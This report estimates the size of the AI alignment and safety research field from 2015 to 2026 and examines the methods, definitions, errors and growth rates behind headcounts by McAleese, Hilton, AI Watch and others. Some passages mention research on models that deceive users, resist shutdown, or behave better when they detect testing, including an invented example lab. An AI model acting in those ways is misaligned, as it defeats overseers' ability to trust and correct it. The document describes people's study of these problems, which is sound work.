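# How many people work on AI alignment, and on how many research agendas: the estimates from 2015 to 2026

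## What is being counted, and why people count it

Technical AI safety research looks for technical ways to make AI systems safe. It includes experiments on existing models and mathematics about systems that nobody has built yet. Since about 2015, forum authors, career advisers, journalists and bibliometricians (who study publication records) have tried to count the people doing this research and the distinct lines of research they pursue. Most of the figures are rough estimates, each made by one or two people, and the estimators differ on what work belongs to the field.

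Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the word in roughly this way, so it counts research on preventing people from misusing AI as safety but not as alignment. Other authors treat the two words as synonyms. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), a forum post that counts the field organisation by organisation, defines both as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. That definition excludes engineers who make self-driving cars safer and people who study bias in AI.

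### The work, and its border with governance

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. One example from 80,000 Hours is a paper on how AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learns chess. The hope for safety is that researchers could use interpretability to find a model's plan to deceive people before the model acts on it.

Evaluations test a model from the outside. METR, a non-profit that assesses whether new models could cause catastrophic harm, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities.

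Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. A typical problem is that a machine cannot reach its goal once somebody switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist being switched off. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists this among the core difficulties of the field. A theorist might try to specify, on paper, an agent that works towards its goal and still lets people shut it down.

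Governance work deals with laws, standards, company policies and international agreements. The 2022 post classes it as non-technical, together with "meta-level" work such as the post itself. Technical and governance work can overlap, since a laboratory can test a model for dangerous capabilities either to learn whether it has them or to give legislators a striking example. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a 2023 list of research, lists the second kind of testing separately, as groundwork for regulation, and includes it mainly to mark the difference. Some organisations do both technical and governance work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an update of the 2022 post by the same author, counts 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute on its technical list and 25 on its non-technical list.

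A larger difficulty is that plenty of relevant research is not labelled "safety". The 2023 list has an entry for the ordinary methods companies use to train chatbots to be helpful and harmless. Its editors guessed that about 1,000 people worked on these methods, and said this was "not really an agenda". The 2022 post put the whole technical field at about 300 people, so one decision about what to include can affect a count more than everything else in it.

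A count's coverage is the share of existing people or agendas that it includes. Nobody knows this share exactly, because nobody has a full list to compare the count with. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* cites a 2025 total of 1,100 technical and non-technical people, and suggests that it may be too low because it includes only organisations that describe their own work as AI safety. The article's own estimate is "a few thousand". If that means 3,000, the 2025 total covers 37%, though the article's estimate may also include a somewhat wider group.

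### People, hours and agendas

A headcount includes everyone who does the work, however much of their time they spend on it. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time, or several part-time people whose hours add up to the same amount. UNCTAD's *Employed in R&D in FTE*, a definition from the United Nations trade and development body, calculates FTE by dividing the hours spent on research in a period by the hours people conventionally work in that period. Eustat's *Personell (R&D)*, from the Basque statistics office, classes anyone who spends at least 90% of the working day on research as full-time and anyone who spends between about 10% and 90% as part-time, and it excludes security guards. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for R&D statistics, separates researchers from technicians and from other supporting staff.

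Counts of AI safety researchers are looser. The 2022 post uses "researcher" for scientists, engineers and analysts. It first says that it counts only people who work full time, then that it is really counting full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work 20 hours a week count as one. These two rules can give quite different totals for the same group.

An agenda is a line of research with its own problem, method and account of how success would reduce risk. No standard rule sets the boundaries between agendas. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* (2025), which explains an annual list of agendas, allows work to be grouped by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The resulting agendas vary in size and coherence. The review describes Anthropic's research on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a neural network,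 as very coherent, and "iterative alignment" as enormous and leaderless. The editors split and merged agendas as they wrote, and they warn that the scheme suits that year only. One person can also appear under several agendas, so adding up the names under each would overstate the workforce.

Granularity is how finely a list divides the field. The 2023 list put several groups' tests under one entry for "various capability evaluations", including work on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Two years later, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) had separate entries for capabilities, autonomy, weapons of mass destruction, and situational awareness. There was probably more such research by then, but the editors also divided it more finely, so we can't tell from the number of entries alone how much the research grew.

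An invented group of ten people illustrates the problem. They belong to a laboratory that studies whether language models deceive their users. Three researchers work on this full time. Six more, some engineers and some doctoral students, spend half their week on it. The tenth person runs the office. Part of the group looks inside models. One project tries to locate the internal activity that goes with lying, and another builds an alarm to detect it in everyday use. The rest test models from outside. One of their projects checks whether a model misleads customers to meet a sales target, and the other checks whether a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested.

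| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count every name on the staff page | 10 researchers |
| Add up research time (3 full-time, 6 at half time) | 6 researchers |
| Count only those who do the research full time | 3 researchers |
| Group the work by aim (all of it concerns deception) | 1 agenda |
| Group it by method (looking inside, testing from outside) | 2 agendas |
| Group it by project | 4 agendas |

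Each of these rules is defensible. A careless counter gets ten from organisations' own web pages, which the 2022 post ranks as its most reliable source, and the post's two statements about full-time work yield three and six. The choices of how to count researchers and how to count agendas also compound, so one author could report ten researchers per agenda and another 0.75, a thirteenfold difference, for the same laboratory doing the same work.

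### What the numbers are for

The commonest reason for counting is to judge how neglected the field is. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* estimates the good that an extra person can do as the product of a problem's scale, its solvability and its neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because people take the best opportunities first, so each newcomer to a crowded field tends to achieve less. The framework scores it in powers of ten: a problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points, one with 1,000 gets 6, and one with 10,000 gets 4. For $N$ staff that comes to

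$$12 - 2\log_{10} N.$$

Doubling the staff therefore lowers a problem's score by only 0.6 points. The counts are rough, but for this purpose an error of a factor of two hardly changes the result.

The choice of definition can distort an estimate more than errors in arithmetic. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. Someone who counts only self-described alignment researchers, but measures scale by all the harm AI might do, will make the field look emptier than it is. The framework usually counts only direct effort, meaning people who consciously work on the problem, and accounts for indirect effort, such as commercial work that happens to help, under solvability. That is a defensible reason to leave out the chatbot trainers, provided that the solvability estimate does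 include indirect effort.

Counts also guide careers and funding. The 2023 list's editors argued that nobody can improve how resources are allocated without knowing how they are allocated now, and that most existing maps of the field were too old to help. MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety work, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to find out which skills employers lacked. A total for the whole field helps little with such decisions. The forum post *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues for asking how neglected each solution is, since a crowded problem can contain an approach that almost nobody has taken up.

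That requires counting people by agenda. The 2023 list gives rough guesses of 80 FTEs for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct piece by piece what a model computes, and one for a proposal to base AI motivation on the human brain's social instincts. Its editors thought, with "low confidence", that mechanistic interpretability probably had enough people already. Counts by agenda also help show whether the field's ideas are spreading or concentrating. A workforce can double because newcomers start new lines of research or because they all join the two or three largest, and the total would be the same in both cases.

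### Growth rates and revisions

Neglectedness forgives a rough count, but growth does not. If a count finds $N_1$ people at one date and $N_2$ people $t$ years later, the annual growth rate is

$$g = \left(\frac{N_2}{N_1}\right)^{1/t} - 1.$$

A field that goes from 100 people to 200 in three years grows by $2^{1/3} - 1$, or 26% a year, rather than 33%, because growth compounds. The staff-list totals for technical research grew at the same rate, from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. If the first count misses people whom the later count includes, the calculated growth rate will be too high. For example, if the count of 100 missed a third of the people, the field really began at 150 and grew by only 10% a year to reach 200.

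A reader of the 2025 update noticed that it estimated over 100 researchers for 2016, whereas the 2022 post had estimated fewer than 50. The author explained that the new list included more organisations and that the method of backcasting, which means estimating an earlier year's total from today's data, had changed. The old method assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew evenly to its present size. The new method assumes that each has been its present size since it was founded. An organisation that opened in 2015 and now has ten researchers is therefore counted as having one researcher in 2015 by the old method and ten by the new. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, is counted as having 30 safety researchers from its first year. The author conceded to another reader that the early totals were too high.

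Revising the starting estimate can change a growth rate a lot. Growth from 50 people in 2016 to about 600 in 2025 is 32% a year, but from 100 people it is 22%. A revision only changes how well an estimate describes the past, so a growth rate is meaningful only if both of its ends come from the same definition, list and method. The same caution applies to counts of research output. The 2025 edition of the annual list of agendas has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before. The editors explain, "We looked harder and the field has grown," but do not say how much of the increase came from each.

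The evidence comes from several kinds of record, and each leaves out different people. Staff lists add up the estimated staff of each named organisation, which works badly for independent researchers. The 2022 post counted authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, as a separate group until a reader pointed out that several of them already appeared under their employers. Pooled guesses combine the estimates of several people or sources. Company counts cover the safety teams inside AI developers, where many employees may work on safety only some of the time. Publication data cover authors and papers but miss people who never publish. Surveys cover only the people who choose to answer, and training records only those who enrol. For agendas, the main source is the landscape review, a list of current research that its editors compile by hand, usually with the names of the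 people behind each line of work. Taxonomies sort the field's problems and methods under headings fixed in advance, while text clustering uses software to group papers by their wording. The editors of the 2025 landscape review also tried automated clustering and reported that "it wasn't very good".

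## Counts built from lists of organisations

The figures of 300 technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025 come from two forum posts by Stephen McAleese. He adds up the estimated staff of every AI safety organisation he can find, a method he calls an organisational estimate. He published the tables, so anyone can redo the sums and trace a change in the total to particular organisations. The sums contain a few small mistakes. A bigger problem is that the two lists differ in ways that can be mistaken for growth in the field.

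### The count of September 2022

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* drew on four kinds of source. McAleese ranked organisations' own staff pages first, followed by asking people who worked there, scraping publications, and LinkedIn's staff figures. When scraping DeepMind's publications, he counted each author once across papers with a safety tag, but for OpenAI he first had to decide by hand which papers concerned safety. Each row has an estimate, a 95% confidence interval and a grade for the amount of information behind it. Anthropic's row has an estimate of 15 people, an interval from 5 to 40, and a grade of "low".

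McAleese had to use his judgement even when an organisation listed all its staff. He found 40 people on the website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns. He was willing to count students and interns as full-time researchers, but he doubted that all of them worked at CHAI full time, so he estimated 25. One reader counted only people doing recognisable alignment research and got about six from the same website.

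The largest row is "Other", with 80 people. McAleese looked up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in about six months and counted those who did not work at an organisation already in the table. The row includes independent researchers, master's and doctoral students studying AI safety, and people on training programmes such as SERI MATS (now MATS). The other 21 rows add up to 197, for a total of 277.

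The published range of 99 to 558 comes from adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. The true total would be at either end only if every row were wrong in the same direction, so the range is too wide if the errors in different rows are independent. In that case, taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of roughly 200 to 370, with the "Other" row alone accounting for more than half of the remaining uncertainty. But the errors aren't really independent, because one person made nearly all of these judgements, with one idea of what AI safety research is. If that idea was too strict for DeepMind, it was probably too strict for OpenAI as well. A realistic range is therefore wider than 200 to 370 but narrower than 99 to 558. 80,000 Hours reused the table, with slightly different categories, in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential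 risk from AI?* (2023), and got a mean of 267.

The non-technical rows add up to 86, with a range from 41 to 203. McAleese rounded 277 up to 300 and 86 up to 100, so his headline total of 400 is 37 higher than the sum of his tables.

After public comments from readers, McAleese cut his estimate for CHAI from 30 to 25 and his estimate for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, from 15 to 10. He also added groups at Carnegie Mellon University and in Prague. One reader had it "on good word" that well under ten people focused on safety at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington. McAleese kept his estimate of ten because he saw a core group of about five, another 20 to 30 people around them, and over 20 publications that year, though only about half of those concerned AI governance.

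He estimated the growth rate from a second table, which he did not update when he revised the first. It still has CHAI at 30 and MIRI at 15, lists 50 for the Alignment Forum instead of 80 for "Other", and totals 237. An exponential curve fitted to the totals he derived from this table gives growth of 28% a year since 2000. He extrapolates twice in the post, once from about 200 researchers in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028, which requires growth of 31% a year, and once from about 300 to 1,000 by 2030, which requires 16%.

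### The count of September 2025

Three years later McAleese looked for organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and reports what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS also gave him data. McAleese told a reader that he estimated the staff numbers himself by visiting the websites. He used team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's published output, and he describes the final number in each row as "an intuitive guess".

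McAleese included organisations that focused on, or contributed significantly to, the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). At the large AI companies, he counted teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from the companies' research agendas. He accepted that this leaves out staff who work on safety some of the time, and said he might be underestimating the number of staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

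The post exists in two versions, one on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum and one on LessWrong, and their totals differ. "Active" excludes three groups that McAleese lists as having closed in 2024, with 25 FTEs between them: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Sam Bowman's group at New York University. (MIRI still exists. It reappears in the non-technical table as an advocacy organisation, with a starting date of 2024.)

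| Technical FTEs | EA Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total given in the text | 645 | 629 |
| Active total given in the text | 620 | 604 |
| Total in the table's footer | 645 | 645 |
| Rows in the table | 70 | 69 |
| What the rows add up to | 649 | 629 |
| What the active rows add up to | 624 | 604 |

Most of the difference comes from Apart Research, which appears twice in the EA Forum table, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A LessWrong reader asked whether the two rows separated the core team from volunteers at its research hackathons, and McAleese replied that it was a mistake. The LessWrong table now has a single row with 30 FTEs, and he corrected the total in the text but not the footer. The EA Forum footer is also four short of the sum of the rows above it. The last two rows, Roman Yampolskiy (1) and the company Softmax (3), add up to four, so McAleese probably added them after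 working out the total.

The active total of 604 is the best figure to use, because it agrees with its own table. However, the LessWrong text gives 67 active organisations, and the table has 66. Neither version gives a range for any row, so the 2025 total has no published margin of error, although McAleese made it in much the same way as the earlier total.

The non-technical count is looser. The LessWrong text and one copy of the EA Forum post give 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but the table under the text lists 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. The definition also widened, from non-technical researchers in 2022 to anyone working on AI safety at policy, governance or advocacy organisations by 2025. McAleese's 2025 estimate includes 20 people at the protest group Pause AI and 50 at the European AI Office, which helps to enforce the EU's AI law. Only 161 of the 489 FTEs are in rows labelled "research".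 The figures of 86 and 500 therefore cover different groups of people.

The post also reports growth of about 30% a year for non-technical work, based on a linear model. A linear model adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls as the total rises. The 30% must therefore be some kind of average over the period.

### How 277 became 604

Neither post breaks down the difference between the two technical totals, so the breakdown below is this report's own calculation from the published tables. It matches organisations by name and counts closed ones as zero in 2025. It also treats the first list's cooperative AI lab at Carnegie Mellon as the same group as Vincent Conitzer's row on the second, because Conitzer directs that lab.

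| Part of the count | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 organisations named in 2022 | 197 | 223 | +26 |
| 29 organisations dated 2023 or later | 0 | 238 | +238 |
| 20 organisations dated 2022 or earlier but missing from the first list | 0 | 143 | +143 |
| "Other" | 80 | 0 | −80 |
| Total | 277 | 604 | +327 |

Organisations from the first list gained 26 people, and Apart Research, which went from 4 to 30, accounts for the whole net gain. The other 20 organisations had 193 people in both 2022 and 2025. Anthropic gained 25 people and DeepMind 10, but the three closures removed 28, and Encultured AI, a small company with two researchers in 2022, is not on the second list. The growth is fragile because it depends on the Apart Research row, which McAleese has already had to correct once. CHAI's fall from 25 to 10, on the other hand, may understate growth. It looks like a change of judgement,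 since a researcher there puts the present number at 18.

New organisations account for most of the rise, and most of their 238 people do represent growth. More than half work at four places: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), METR (31), the interpretability company Goodfire (29) and Apollo Research (19), which tests models for deception. But some were already in the field. The 2022 post's "Other" row included doctoral students such as Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo. The second count dropped that row and added one for Apollo. Nobody has worked out how many of the 80 people in the "Other" row also moved to organisations that the second count added.

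The 143 people at older organisations mainly reflect the 2025 list's wider coverage. The Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), MATS (20), the research centre Constellation (18) and David Bau's interpretability group (12) all existed in 2022 according to McAleese's own dates, but his first list has no row for any of them. Some of the older organisations had surely grown by 2025, so 143 is close to the most people the first count could have missed there. The first count also included some people at these organisations. MATS had about 31 fellows in the summer of 2022, by one reader's estimate, and some of them were counted under "Other". Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, was on the first non-technical list with 4 people and is on both lists in 2025, with 5 technical FTEs and 20 non-technical ones.

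Dropping the "Other" category reduced the second list's coverage. The list omits most independent researchers, trainees and students outside the named groups, though they were still in the field in 2025. Only a couple of individuals, such as the brain-based alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, have their own rows. McAleese has said he might bring the category back.

The raw totals give growth of 30% a year from 2022 to 2025. A fairer comparison leaves out "Other" and adds the 20 missed organisations to the 2022 count, but this requires guessing their size that year. If they already had their 2025 staff, the named organisations grew from 340 to 604 people, or 21% a year. If they had almost nobody, growth was close to 45% a year, and if they were half their 2025 size, it was 31%. The raw figure of 30% is therefore reasonable, but partly by luck, because adding the missed organisations raised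 the 2025 total and dropping "Other" lowered it.

This also affects a test that McAleese ran on his old model. The 2022 curve, extended to 2025, gives 484 technical FTEs, about 20% below the 604 that he calls the "true value" in his 2025 post. This comparison tests the change of list as much as the forecast, because up to 143 of the 604 are people whom the first list should have included in 2022, and the second list has no equivalent of the 50 Alignment Forum authors in the data behind the curve.

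### The years before the first count

McAleese had no staff lists from earlier years, so he estimated past headcounts by assuming steady growth at each organisation in the 2022 post and a constant size in the 2025 post. Applying both methods to the 2025 LessWrong table shows how much the estimates depend on that assumption. For the steady-growth method, the calculation starts each organisation at one person and has closed groups reach their listed size in the year they closed.

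| Year | Present size throughout (2025 method) | Steady growth (2022 method) | Evidence from outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | about 25 | at most 30, from one person's memory |
| 2016 | 108 | about 34 | none |
| 2022 | 386 | about 158 | McAleese's count at the time: 197 at named organisations, 277 with "Other" |

DeepMind accounts for 30 of the 56 people counted in 2015. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute have ten each, the Czech company GoodAI has five, and the remaining person is Yampolskiy. A LessWrong reader who was around in 2015 wrote that he would have guessed at most 30 people were then doing what he thought of as research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese conceded the point. The lower figure is much easier to believe, because 30 people at DeepMind is so implausible for 2015. The older method also gives a similar number. But one person's memory from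 ten years earlier isn't strong evidence, and the reader may have had a narrower kind of work in mind.

The choice changes the growth rate over the decade. From 56 people the field grew by

$$\left(\frac{604}{56}\right)^{1/10} - 1 \approx 27\%$$

a year, and from 30 people by

$$\left(\frac{604}{30}\right)^{1/10} - 1 \approx 35\%.$$

It doubled about every 2.9 years at the first rate and about every 2.3 years at the second. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits a lower rate than either, 21% a year. A curve fitted to the logarithms of the rebuilt yearly totals also gives 21%, so the rebuilt series is probably close to the one McAleese used. The rate is low because his curve starts in 2010, when the model's total is already 50 people, and the total barely changes over the next five years.

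One LessWrong reader compared the 21% with growth at OpenAI and other companies, estimated that AI capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, and remarked that safety research seemed to be growing a bit more slowly. However, if the safety field had 30 people in 2015, it also grew by 30–40% a year.

The fitted growth rate fell from 28% in the first post to 21% in the second, but this doesn't show that growth slowed, because under the newer method the total can rise only when a new organisation opens. Anthropic went from 15 safety researchers to 40 between the two posts, but the model counts 40 there from 2021 onwards, so the hiring never appears as growth. The same assumption explains why the model's total for 2022 is 386 people, nearly twice as many as McAleese found at named organisations that year. Assuming steady growth instead gives a total that is too low. It comes to about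 158 for 2022, fewer than he counted, even though the 2025 list includes 20 organisations that he had missed. The likely reason, which McAleese pointed out, is that some organisations grow fast at first and then level off.

The number of organisations depends less on the backcast, because calculating it requires only founding and closing dates. McAleese's fitted growth rate for organisations rose from 14% a year in the first post to 24% in the second. At 14%, the 20 organisations he counted in 2022 would have become about 30 by 2025, but his second list has 66. Excluding the 20 older ones he had missed still leaves 46, so new organisations appeared faster than he expected. The dates are not always right, however. The second list gives 2023 for the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which was already on the first list in 2022.

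An EA Forum reader thought the last points on the 2025 graphs looked more like the top of an S-curve than exponential growth. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the list lacked organisations that would open later in the year. The rebuilt series does flatten, with 605 people in 2024 and 604 in 2025, if the three closed groups still count in the year they closed. Organisations that opened in 2025 add 24 people and the closures remove 25. But the model assumes that existing organisations don't grow, so the series will flatten whenever few new organisations open or new ones haven't been noticed yet. The graph therefore gives little information about hiring.

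### What readers thought was missing

The CHAI researcher raised the broadest objection, arguing that the 2025 post really counts "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". In his own area, academic research on technical safety, he saw plenty of work from groups that don't use the label. The post also overcounts, because some employees of safety organisations do other things, but he expected the undercounting to be larger. McAleese agreed completely, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits the week between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods and would not appear in his count. The CHAI researcher replied that he also meant people who do only safety research but don't call it that. If he is right, the count misses more than part-time work, and better staff numbers from the listed organisations would not correct it.

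He also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that do call their work AI safety. The technical table has one clearly Chinese row, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis of research papers by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, ranks Tsinghua University in Beijing fifth in the world for AI safety research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences enters ETO's top ten when only highly cited papers are counted. Neither institution has a row in either of McAleese's 2025 tables. ETO may define AI safety differently from McAleese, so Tsinghua's count under his definition could be small, but it is unlikely to be zero.

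Readers said some rows were too low and others too high. The CHAI researcher called the ten FTEs for his own centre "a major undercount" and estimated 18. A LessWrong reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. Among the non-technical organisations, someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI, which would cut its row from 25 to about 6. He expected similar overcounts for other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese said he had guessed the relevant fraction of staff for each organisation, and accepted that some of the guesses were too high.

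The insiders' corrections to the technical rows add fewer than 20 people. The LessWrong reader who had asked why the 2016 estimate more than doubled suspected that the count missed far more. He had noticed that McAleese always revised past years upward, and suggested that each new count finds people who had already been in the field for years and should have been in the previous one. If the pattern continued, the true 2025 total would be 50–100% above the estimate, or about 900 to 1,200. McAleese called this a good observation, but he attributed the revisions to the longer list and the new backcast, and did not say whether he found 50–100% plausible.

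In the tables, the older method gives only about 34 people for 2016 even with the longer list. The new backcast is therefore enough to explain the revision for that year, so the revision is not evidence that the present count is too low.

However, the first count did miss people in 2022. The 20 older organisations absent from it had about 52 people that year if they grew steadily, or up to 143 if they were already at their present size. That is 19–52% of the 277 people McAleese reported, or somewhat less after allowing for "Other". If the 2025 count misses people at the same rate, the true total would be about 720 to 920, and the top of that range is about the bottom of the reader's range. But this estimate covers only organisations that McAleese found when he looked again three years later. People in university and company groups on neither list would add to the total, and the tables don't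 show how many there are.

### A count for 2026

The nearest thing so far to a 2026 edition of McAleese's count is a project for MATS Research. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt, over several weeks that spring, to find every organisation in AI safety, including those that do policy or train newcomers, and to determine or estimate each one's headcount and annual spending. The project relied almost entirely on public information, so it probably has the same difficulty as McAleese's count in including people who do safety research under another name. The notes don't include the results, which their writer expected MATS to publish in a formal report later that year.

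## Informal guesses and pooled estimates

Before McAleese's first list, most of the figures in circulation were guesses by people who knew the field. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* collects several of them from sources that include a presentation, an article on the news site Vox and a 2022 Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. tlevin gives another in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022), a post for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) quotes an older figure from 80,000 Hours.

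| Year | Estimate | Source | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 30 | Todd, writing in 2022 | AI safety researchers |
| 2017 | fewer than 100 | 80,000 Hours | people working on how to make AI safe |
| 2020 | about 50 | Vox | full-time, technical |
| 2021 | fewer than 100 | a presentation | full-time, technical alignment |
| 2022 | about 100 | Todd | AI safety researchers |
| 2022 | 100–200 | tlevin | full-time, technical |
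| 2022 | about 150 | a LessWrong post | full-time, technical |
| 2022 | about 300 | 80,000 Hours | everyone reducing existential risk from AI, technical or not |

Todd's two figures imply growth of 27% a year, almost the same as the 28% from McAleese's 2022 model. But Todd gave both figures in 2022, so he was estimating the 2017 number five years later. In 2017, 80,000 Hours gave a figure of "fewer than 100", which is consistent with 30 people but also with 90. Growth from 90 in 2017 to 100 in 2022 would be only 2% a year. None of these guesses was made in 2015 or 2016, and the figure of at most 30 people for 2015 was recalled later.

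The guesses for 2022 agree fairly well, but they are not all independent. tlevin reached 100–200 by combining older figures ("fewer than 100" for 2017 and "around 50" for 2018) with two looser pieces of evidence. In a survey of effective altruists, 430 people worked on AI, including governance. A training course also reportedly had close to 100 facilitators, most of whom did not do technical safety research. tlevin reasonably calls the result an order-of-magnitude estimate.

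tlevin also tried to put an upper limit on the field's size over the next few years. At a conference in Boston, 89 of about 970 attendees listed technical AI safety as an area of expertise. They used the term loosely, since the first five in alphabetical order were four undergraduates and a doctoral student. tlevin applied the share to 10,000 effective altruists and got about 700 interested people, though 89 in 970 gives about 920.

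Todd explained his estimate of 100 as about ten groups of about ten researchers. McAleese's list from the same year has 197 people in 21 named groups, or between nine and ten per group. Todd's typical group size matches that list, but he counted only about half as many groups. He may have defined a safety group more strictly, or he may have forgotten some.

Counting names on existing lists also left the size of the field uncertain, since the highest count was 21 times the lowest. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* compares several overlapping lists available in 2020. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, 37 of them full-time researchers as far as Leech knew. An annual literature review included about 110 AI researchers who had published in 2019. An 80,000 Hours mailing group had 400 members, almost all junior. The AI Watch database had 778 names.

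### AI Watch

Issa Rice began developing AI Watch in October 2017 to track people and organisations in AI safety. Its basic record is one person's role at one organisation, with dates where contributors could find them. AI Watch has no firm rules for inclusion, and someone can qualify by writing a couple of blog posts or managing a safety organisation's office. At companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, Rice tries to add only the people who work on safety, but adds everyone if he can't tell who does.

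In June 2024 the database had 9,061 positions, 6,172 of them with no known end date, which makes it hard to tell who still held the job and who had left. Rice's page for MIRI lists 185 people, including the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, while McAleese estimated that MIRI had ten researchers in 2022. The 64 people listed under the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, include Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, and the actor Morgan Freeman.

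Adding up the organisations' lists would also count many people more than once. The database has 199 people with positions at two or more organisations, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, appears under ten. Some duplicates are harder to find because the names differ. Beth Barnes and Elizabeth Barnes are the same person but have separate entries under CHAI. The list for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative includes both a Jaan Tallinn and a Jan Tallinn.

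The database also cannot be filtered for technical researchers, because only 49 positions are labelled "technical research" and 8,928 have no subject label. Its dates do not give a reliable growth rate. The number of positions with a known start date rises from 359 for 2015 to 931 for 2021, then falls to 534 for 2023. McAleese's lists show many new organisations in 2022 and 2023, so the fall probably means that contributors had not yet added all the recent positions.

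These problems mostly inflate the raw count. But AI Watch is also missing many independent researchers and interns, so dividing the total by a fixed number would not correct the count. Anyone using the database has to judge, organisation by organisation, how many of the listed people currently work on safety.

### Hilton's pooled estimate

Benjamin Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, did this for 80,000 Hours and combined the result with two other estimates. He wanted the number of FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI, so he left out people still building the skills for such a job, and engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but were mainly for something else. He also excluded work on other AI risks that might help indirectly, and work on neighbouring problems such as preventing wars between great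 powers. Where people split their time, he counted only the part they spent on existential risk.

His first estimate came from AI Watch. For each organisation, he looked at how many staff and researchers the database listed, including how many staff it listed for 2022, and judged how many FTEs fitted his definition. For the second, he divided Leech's organisations into technical and governance groups and added an estimate of relevant university research. For the third, he took McAleese's 2022 table and moved a few organisations between categories. The table below gives each mean, with its 90% interval in brackets.

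| Input | Technical FTEs | Governance FTEs | Sum of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |

Hilton took the geometric mean of the three, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root. For technical work this gives

$$\sqrt[3]{196 \times 580 \times 267} \approx 312,$$

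and for governance

$$\sqrt[3]{151 \times 100 \times 81} \approx 107.$$

The sum is 419, which Hilton published as "around 400", about three quarters of them technical.

A geometric mean suits estimates that may be wrong by a factor of two or three, because one very high input affects it less than it affects an ordinary average. The ordinary averages add up to 458. Leaving out Leech and taking the geometric mean of the other two gives 339. To one significant figure, the estimate is therefore 300, 400 or 500 people, depending on which inputs and which kind of average are used, and reasonable people could choose differently.

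The AI Watch and McAleese inputs have almost identical totals, 347 and 348, but technical work makes up 56% of the first and 77% of the second. The agreement on the total is probably a coincidence, and it does little to support either estimate of the number of people doing technical research.

Hilton also estimated how many people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff. He used AI Watch to find the ratio of researchers to all staff at organisations with enough data, and estimated a mean of 770 people in these roles, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357. 80,000 Hours published this as "around 800" and warned that it was highly uncertain.

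### Why the academic input is so high

Leech's technical figure, as Hilton adapted it, is about three times AI Watch's and about twice McAleese's. AI Watch and McAleese count people at known safety organisations, plus some independent researchers and students. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that this method misses useful work by academics in neighbouring areas. For example, making a system robust to noise is ordinary computer science but may also help with safety.

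Leech starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimates the relevant fraction $r$ of their work:

$$r = (c\,k + s)\,l.$$

Here $c$ is the share of AI work that improves capabilities, $s$ is the share on short-term safety, $k$ is the fraction of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and $l$ is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. With the illustrative values of 90% for $c$, 2% for $s$, 5% for $k$ and 10% for $l$, $r$ is 0.65%, equivalent to about 550 to 670 people. Leech then treats this work as 80% less effective per unit than work aimed explicitly at the long-term problem, which leaves the equivalent of 110 to 130 people.

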